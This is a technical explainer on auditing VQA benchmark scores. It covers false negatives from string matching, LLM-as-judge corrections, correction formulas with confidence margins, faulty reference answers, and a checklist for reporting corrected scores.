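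Ye and colleagues repeated the whole audit with a second text-only judge, moonshot-v1-8k. The two judges agreed on 89.5% of the answers. The first accepted 31.5% of the error pool and the second 33.7%, and their acceptance rates across the six benchmarks had a correlation of 0.999. The audit is therefore more reliable for a benchmark's total than for any one answer. Both judges used the same references and did not see the image, so their agreement is not evidence that the references are correct.

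The table gives the share of errors that the first judge accepted. The counts for the commercial models follow from their scores and sample sizes.

| Benchmark | Four open models | Average correction, open models | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-VQA | 28.5–47.7% | +9.2 | 47 of 118 | 40 of 193 |
| TextVQA | 21.2–32.2% | +4.9 | 27 of 87 | 23 of 90 |
| DocVQA | 18.9–46.1% | +2.4 | 7 of 9 | 7 of 23 |
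| InfographicVQA | 7.2–9.2% | +2.5 | 5 of 10 | 8 of 84 |
| ChartQA, human-written | 6.6–14.1% | +2.8 | 4 of 13 | 3 of 19 |
| ChartQA, machine-generated | 0–4.1% | +0.2 | 2 of 7 | 7 of 23 |

A model that makes few errors gains little from the correction, even when the judge accepts a large share of them. On DocVQA, the judge accepted 46.1% of Qwen2.5-VL's errors, but this raised the model's score by only 2.9 points. The judge accepted 7 of GPT-5.4's 9 errors (77.8%), which raised its score by 3.5 points.

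The overall figure of 31.5% mostly reflects ST-VQA, which has 26,074 of the questions and accounts for about 70% of the open models' errors and more than 80% of the errors that the judge accepted. On charts, the open models' errors are nearly all real. Sonnet 4.6 is an exception on the machine-generated half of ChartQA, where the judge accepted 7 of its 23 errors. The sample is small, but the difference from the open models is too large to be chance alone, and it may come from how Sonnet words its answers.

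### Which kinds of answer fail most often

Ye and colleagues sorted the questions into four types using simple rules, such as the first words of the question and the form of the reference answer. They put answers that fit none of the four types in a separate group.

| Answer type | Share of all questions | Errors the judge accepted, open models |
|---|---|---|
| Single values (numbers, dates, yes or no) | 26% | 21.1% |
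| Text read from the image, including names | 23% | 36.4% |
| Codes, such as room numbers | 5% | 21.4% |
| Lists and other answers with several parts | 4% | 39.2% |
| Everything else | 42% | not listed |

Lists fail most often because they can differ from the reference in their order, separators and joining words as well as in their items. Text from the image fails when a model copies more or less of it than the annotator did. For one question about the name of a medication, the reference is "SEPTRA", so a model that answers "SEPTRA Suspension" is marked wrong even though it read the label correctly.

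Answer type explains only part of the difference between the benchmarks. Single values make up 86.4% of the machine-generated half of ChartQA, while text from the image makes up 47.4% of TextVQA. But even for single values, the judge accepted 21.1% of marked errors overall and at most 4.1% on machine-generated ChartQA, so the rate must be much higher elsewhere. One likely reason is that ChartQA's relaxed accuracy compares numbers by value.

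Ye and colleagues tested this by calculating how much of the variation in the judge's verdicts each grouping explains. Benchmark name explained 5.0%, a simple split into numbers and text 3.3%, and the four answer types 2.4%. Their conclusions emphasise answer types, but benchmark name is a better predictor of false negatives. Answer types best predicted which marks change when the prompt changes, though they explained only 1.8% of that variation. A breakdown by type is still useful because it shows developers which rule needs fixing.

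### From the audit to a corrected score

If the audit accepts a share *a* of the errors, then

corrected score = official score + (100 − official score) × *a*

InternVL3 scored 84.3 on ST-VQA, so 15.7% of its answers were marked wrong, and the judge accepted 47.7% of those. The corrected score is 84.3 + 15.7 × 0.477 = 91.8.

The formula assumes that each answer is either right or wrong. Under ANLS, "Air France" already scores 0.9, so accepting it should add only 0.1. Ye and colleagues' DocVQA figures fit the formula exactly, which suggests that they first converted the ANLS scores to right-or-wrong marks. To correct an ordinary ANLS average, a developer should add up the missing part of each accepted answer's score, divide by the number of questions, and add the result to the average.

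A correction can also show that matching isn't the main problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 61.4 on ST-VQA, the lowest of the six models. It made 193 errors on its sample of 500 questions, and the judge accepted 40 of them as correct, which raises the score to 69.4. This correction of 8.0 points is large (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 10.4), but 153 errors remain. GPT-5.4 has a corrected score of 85.8 on a sample of the same size, and the judge would have had to accept 122 of Sonnet's 193 errors for Sonnet to match it. Correcting both scores widens the gap between the two models from 15.0 to 16.4 points.

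Some of the remaining 153 errors could be refusals, empty or partial answers, or correct answers marked wrong because the reference is wrong, rather than misread signs. A text-only judge cannot tell these cases apart, so someone has to check the answers against the images.

Few developers will audit every error, and a random sample is usually enough. If they read *n* errors, the 95% margin on the corrected score is about

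1.96 × (100 − official score) × √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*)

For InternVL3 on ST-VQA with 200 sampled errors, the margin is 1.96 × 15.7 × √(0.477 × 0.523/200), or about ±1.1 points. Halving it takes four times as many answers. A lower official score widens the margin, because each sampled error then represents a larger part of the total. With Sonnet's figures, 200 sampled errors would give about ±2.2 points.

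This margin covers only the uncertainty from choosing which errors to read. On a benchmark with a few hundred questions, the choice of questions adds more uncertainty. Sonnet's score of 69.4 on 500 questions has a margin of about ±4 points from the choice of questions, even if every verdict is right.

### Wrong answers that the rule accepted

Ye and colleagues audited only the error pool, so their correction can raise a score but never lower it. The full formula also needs *f*, the share of the answers marked right that are in fact wrong:

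corrected score = official score × (1 − *f*) + (100 − official score) × *a*

If 2% of InternVL3's accepted answers on ST-VQA were wrong, its score would drop by 1.7 points, from 91.8 to about 90.1.

The 2% figure is an assumption, but older human evaluations give it some support. Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues (2023) asked their raters about all the sampled answers, including those that string matching had accepted. Of the 10,000 answers from the version of ViLBERT that chose from a list, trained and tested on GQA, 128 had an automatic score of 90% or more but were rejected by at least four of five raters. The model's accuracy on GQA was about 67%, so this is about 1.9% of the accepted answers. In one case from VQAv2, the model counted six animals and six of the ten annotators had also written "6", but four of five raters rejected that answer.

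In some tests by Agrawal and colleagues, accuracy was lower when humans marked the answers than when marking was automatic. This happened on VQAv2 for models trained on VQAv2 or GQA, and on GQA for models trained on GQA. When the researchers looked at examples, they found mistakes in the reference answers. On most test sets, human marking raised scores more for models trained on a different dataset. This narrowed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar datasets but did not close it, so the models' real mistakes explained the rest.

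A check of newer models found errors mainly in the opposite direction from Ye and colleagues. *VisualNeedle* (2026) is a benchmark of 300 questions about tiny details in crowded images. Its scorer tries exact match first and sends the failures to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also sees the image. Three reviewers then checked 1,800 answers from six runs of Gemini and Doubao models:

| | Reviewers: right | Reviewers: wrong |
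|---|---|---|
| Scorer: right | 790 | 61 |
| Scorer: wrong | 3 | 946 |

The scorer accepted 61 wrong answers and rejected 3 correct ones, so *f* is 61/851, or 7.2%, and *a* is 3/949, or 0.3%. The full formula lowers the accuracy from 47.3% to 44.1%. Checking only the answers marked wrong would have found the 3 correct ones and raised the score by 0.2 points, when it should have fallen by 3.2.

The two audits differ because they used different scorers. A string rule rejects many correct answers, and a judge that rechecks the rejected answers recovers most of them. The remaining errors come mostly from the judge being too lenient. For example, when a question asked for the second item to the left of a monkey and the reference was "Cat", the judge accepted "A Hello Kitty doll". Checking accepted answers is therefore more important when the scorer is more lenient.

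Checking accepted answers needs a large sample, because they usually make up most of the score. Suppose a developer reads 200 of InternVL3's accepted answers and finds 4 wrong. The estimate is 2%, but the true share could be anywhere from 0.8% to 5.0% by the Wilson method, which calculates confidence intervals and works with small counts. The deduction from the score could then be 0.7 to 4.2 points, a wider range than the one from checking 200 marked errors. With these figures, the most efficient plan is to draw about three in five of the human-checked answers from the accepted ones.

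Wrong references remain a problem even when a text-only judge checks both groups. *DatBench* (2026), which built a cleaner test set out of existing benchmarks, found many questions with a wrong reference, ambiguous wording or an image too blurred to answer from. It looked closely at questions that every model in a varied group of strong models had failed, since these are either faulty or very hard.

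Models agreeing on the same wrong answer is a stronger sign that the reference is wrong. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) tested three models on MMStar, a multiple-choice benchmark of 1,500 questions. On 134 questions (8.9%), every model that gave a readable answer chose the same option, and it was not the reference. These references may be wrong, but a person has to check each one because models often make the same mistakes. When two of the three models were both marked wrong, they chose the same option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% if their choices had been unrelated.

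Some of the saved results in Ye and colleagues' audit also had incomplete reference lists, which they restored in 17,643 rows. Before any judge was involved, the restored lists appear to have raised the automatic score by 3.3 points for text read from the image and 4.0 points for codes. If the audit's official scores predate the restoration, as their definitions suggest, some of the false negatives are answers that the benchmark itself would have accepted. The corrections would then overstate the error caused by the benchmarks' rules, although the corrected scores would still be valid.

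### Why charts give a different picture

*Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* reports a kappa of 0.95 on ChartQA between string matching and two researchers, who ignored differences in formatting, units and wording. This seems to contradict the audit. If agreement were this close everywhere, VQA scores would not need auditing.

The two results fit together once they are on the same scale. The researchers checked answers marked right as well as answers marked wrong, so the many clear cases count towards their agreement. Ye and colleagues report the acceptable share of the errors alone. Assuming that the official rule accepts no wrong answers, InternVL3's figures in the audit can be turned into a kappa between the official marks and the judged ones:

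| Benchmark | Official score | Acceptable share of errors | Kappa implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA, machine-generated | 94.0 | 4.0% | 0.98 |
| ChartQA, human-written | 77.7 | 10.0% | 0.93 |
| ST-VQA | 84.3 | 47.7% | 0.65 |

The two halves of ChartQA lie on either side of 0.95, so the check and the audit agree about charts. ST-VQA is far lower. The check therefore supports string matching on ChartQA but not on signs and labels.

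ChartQA is an easy case for answer matching because 75.2% of its answers are numbers, and about two thirds of the rest are single words. The prompt also asked for only the final result, in digits, with the unit exactly as in the chart. The answers came from models that chose their words partly at random, which adds real mistakes that any matching rule would reject. A separate check covered 177 questions that a model got wrong only when it chose its words this way. Only 2.5% of the answers marked wrong were correct but worded differently, while the largest group, 43.4%, were numbers far from the reference.

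Without such a prompt, units can cause matching failures even on charts. *ChartM³* (2025) gives the example of "5 meters", which fails against a reference of "5". Its evaluation therefore uses a judge on ChartQA and also reports the original relaxed accuracy and a version that first removes units and commas. Readers can compare the three scores to see how much of a gap comes from formatting.

### Repairing strings without running the models again

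Ye and colleagues also tried to recover false negatives with fixed rules instead of a judge. They applied three methods to the 166,731 saved answers from the open models. The first trims the model's answer, for example from "Wednesday, May 3, 2006 at 9:00 a.m." to "May 3, 2006", or from a sentence about seven sources to "7". The second accepts more forms of the reference answer as a match. The third does both.

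| Repair | Change in official score | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trim the answers | +0.26 | 31 |
| Widen the references | +1.06 | 0 |
| Both | +1.34 | 4 |

Widening the references raised the score four times as much as trimming the answers did, because most of the models' answers were already short. A wider reference can also accept "Austria and Chile" when the stored answer is a list of the two countries, which trimming cannot do. Lists gained the most from the combined repair (+3.61 points), and text read from the image gained the least (+0.94). The whole repair took about 45 seconds on one 80-core machine.

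The repair recovered 6.16% of all the errors and 17.44% of the false negatives that the judge found. On the human-written half of ChartQA, it added 2.14 points, about three quarters of the judge's average correction. On ST-VQA, it added 1.71 points, less than a fifth of the judge's average correction of 9.2 points.

The remaining 82.56% are hard to correct automatically because the corrections depend on what the words mean. Paraphrases and aliases share too few characters with the reference, and a looser rule soon accepts wrong answers. A rule that ignored any words after the reference would accept "SEPTRA Suspension" for "SEPTRA", but it would also wrongly accept "Boston Marathon" for "Boston".

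Even the cautious rules may have accepted some wrong answers. The combined repair turned about 2,240 errors into correct answers, but only about 2,000 of these were among the false negatives identified by the judge (17.44% of that total). The judge had therefore rejected the other 240 or so. Some of these rejections are probably mistakes, since the judge wrongly rejects about 4.5% of acceptable answers. Other repaired answers may be new false positives, which Ye and colleagues don't count; they count only answers that the repair changed from correct to incorrect. Reading a sample of the repaired answers would settle this.

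### What happens to comparisons between models

The correction changed the ranking of the four open models on only two benchmarks, each time by swapping two adjacent models. Ye and colleagues warn that small gaps are still hard to interpret, because the average correction on ST-VQA, TextVQA and DocVQA (9.2, 4.9 and 2.4 points) is larger than the smallest gap between adjacent models (1.4, 0.3 and 0.5 points).

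Correcting the scores can change a ranking only if some models gain more than others. If every model gained 9.2 points, the gaps would stay the same. On ST-VQA, the corrections ranged from 7.5 points for InternVL3 to 10.8 for Gemma3. The table shows the closest neighbours in the ranking on each of the three benchmarks, followed by the two pairs that swapped places.

| Benchmark | Pair | Official gap | Corrected gap |
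|---|---|---|---|
| ST-VQA | Gemma3 over Llama 3.2 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| TextVQA | Qwen2.5-VL over Llama 3.2 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| DocVQA | Qwen2.5-VL over InternVL3 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| TextVQA | Llama 3.2 over InternVL3 | 1.3 | −0.1 |
| DocVQA | InternVL3 over Llama 3.2 | 1.4 | −0.2 |

The correction widened the gap and kept the order in all three of the closest pairs. In the two pairs that did change order, the corrected scores are only 0.1 and 0.2 points apart, effectively a tie. The corrections changed these gaps by up to about 2.3 points, so an official lead of one or two points on this kind of benchmark is weak evidence that one model is better. Scoring errors of this size would not reverse an eight-point lead.

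The danger is greater when one system answers in an unusual way. In Degtiarev and colleagues' audit, a judge and a program that reads option letters disagreed on 229 marks, all for gpt-5-nano, which answered in prose on about 10% of the questions. They had no disagreements on the two open models. An average over the three models would have hidden this difference.

*Robust and Efficient Continual Model Merging via Global Singular Subspace Separation* (2026) compares methods of combining several trained models into one, and one of its tests, IconQA, uses exact match. The merged models often gave the right option and then kept writing. When the scorer ignored the extra text, most methods gained 6 to 13 points, but one, NUFILT, gained 24. Under this rule, NUFILT was level overall with a version of the paper's own method that skips the optimisation step. The paper reports both scores, so readers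 can see how much of the original difference came from formatting.

A judge doesn't remove the problem if it makes more mistakes on one model than on another. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the standard correction for a score that comes entirely from a judge. If *q*₁ is the share of right answers that the judge accepts and *q*₀ is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, then

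corrected score = (judged score + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

The invented judge from the previous section accepted 134 of 140 right answers and rejected 50 of 60 wrong ones, so its *q*₁ is 0.957 and its *q*₀ is 0.833. If it accepts 60% of a new model's answers to 1,000 questions, the corrected score is (0.600 + 0.833 − 1)/0.790, or about 55%. With this judge, raw scores are too high for models whose true accuracy is below about 80% and too low for models above that.

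Lee and colleagues' confidence interval also includes the uncertainty in *q*₀ and *q*₁. In this example it runs from about 47% to 61%, whereas sampling 1,000 questions would alone give about ±3 points. More than half of the uncertainty comes from the 60 wrong answers that people had marked. Lee and colleagues recommend running a small trial to see which kind of answer needs more human labels, then putting the remaining effort there.

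*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that measuring *q*₀ and *q*₁ once and using them for every model can fail. The denominator *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one no better than chance. Dividing by a small J magnifies any mismatch between the models. On biology questions without images, one judge had a J of 0.09 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's. In one of these comparisons, a correction shared between the two models favoured the weaker one, and its confidence interval excluded the true value. In simulations with a weak judge, the shared correction was sometimes worse than no correction.

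Judges that compare short answers with a reference are usually much better than that, so the effect in VQA should be smaller. But when two models are nearly tied, a small difference in the judge's errors can change their order. Ye and colleagues pool their 570 reviewed answers across all six models and don't report an error rate for each. In the *VisualNeedle* audit, the reviewers' corrections lowered scores by 0 to 4.7 points, depending on the run. Two runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro received 55.3 and 53.0 from the scorer but 52.3 and 53.0 from the reviewers, which reversed their order. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the judge, but the reviewers found no clear sign that it favoured itself, because the scorer inflated its two runs less than the other four.

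### A checklist for auditing and reporting

To audit a score:

1. Save each raw answer, the prompt, the full reference list and the version of the scoring script, and never overwrite them. An early version of Degtiarev and colleagues' program filled in model answers from the references. When they fixed it, the number of questions on which all models agreed against the reference rose elevenfold.
2. Run a more tolerant string rule on the saved answers, such as one that ignores units or text after the answer. List every mark that changes and read a sample of them.
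3. Draw a random sample of at least 200 errors and, for a model with a high score, about 300 answers marked right. To compare models, use the same questions for each.
4. Have two people mark each answer in the same way as when checking a judge, and give refusals, empty answers and cut-off answers their own labels.
5. Calculate *a* from the errors and *f* from the accepted answers, and put both into the full formula.
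6. If a judge does the marking, measure its *q*₀ and *q*₁ separately for each model. When they differ clearly, don't share one correction between models.
7. Look at every question that all the models got wrong with the same answer, because its reference may be wrong.

To report it, Ye and colleagues suggest four parts: the official score, the mix of answer types, the result of the audit, and a separate count of empty, partial and badly formatted answers. A fuller report would include:

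- the official score with the name and version of the rule, so that others can compare it with published results
- the corrected score beside it, never in its place, with its confidence interval
- the number of answers that people read from each group, and whether they saw the images
- the share of errors that were acceptable, for each answer type and each model
- the share of accepted answers that were wrong, or a statement that nobody checked them
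- the judge's name, version and prompt, and its error rates in both directions
- the gap between any two models before and after the correction, with a note if the order changes
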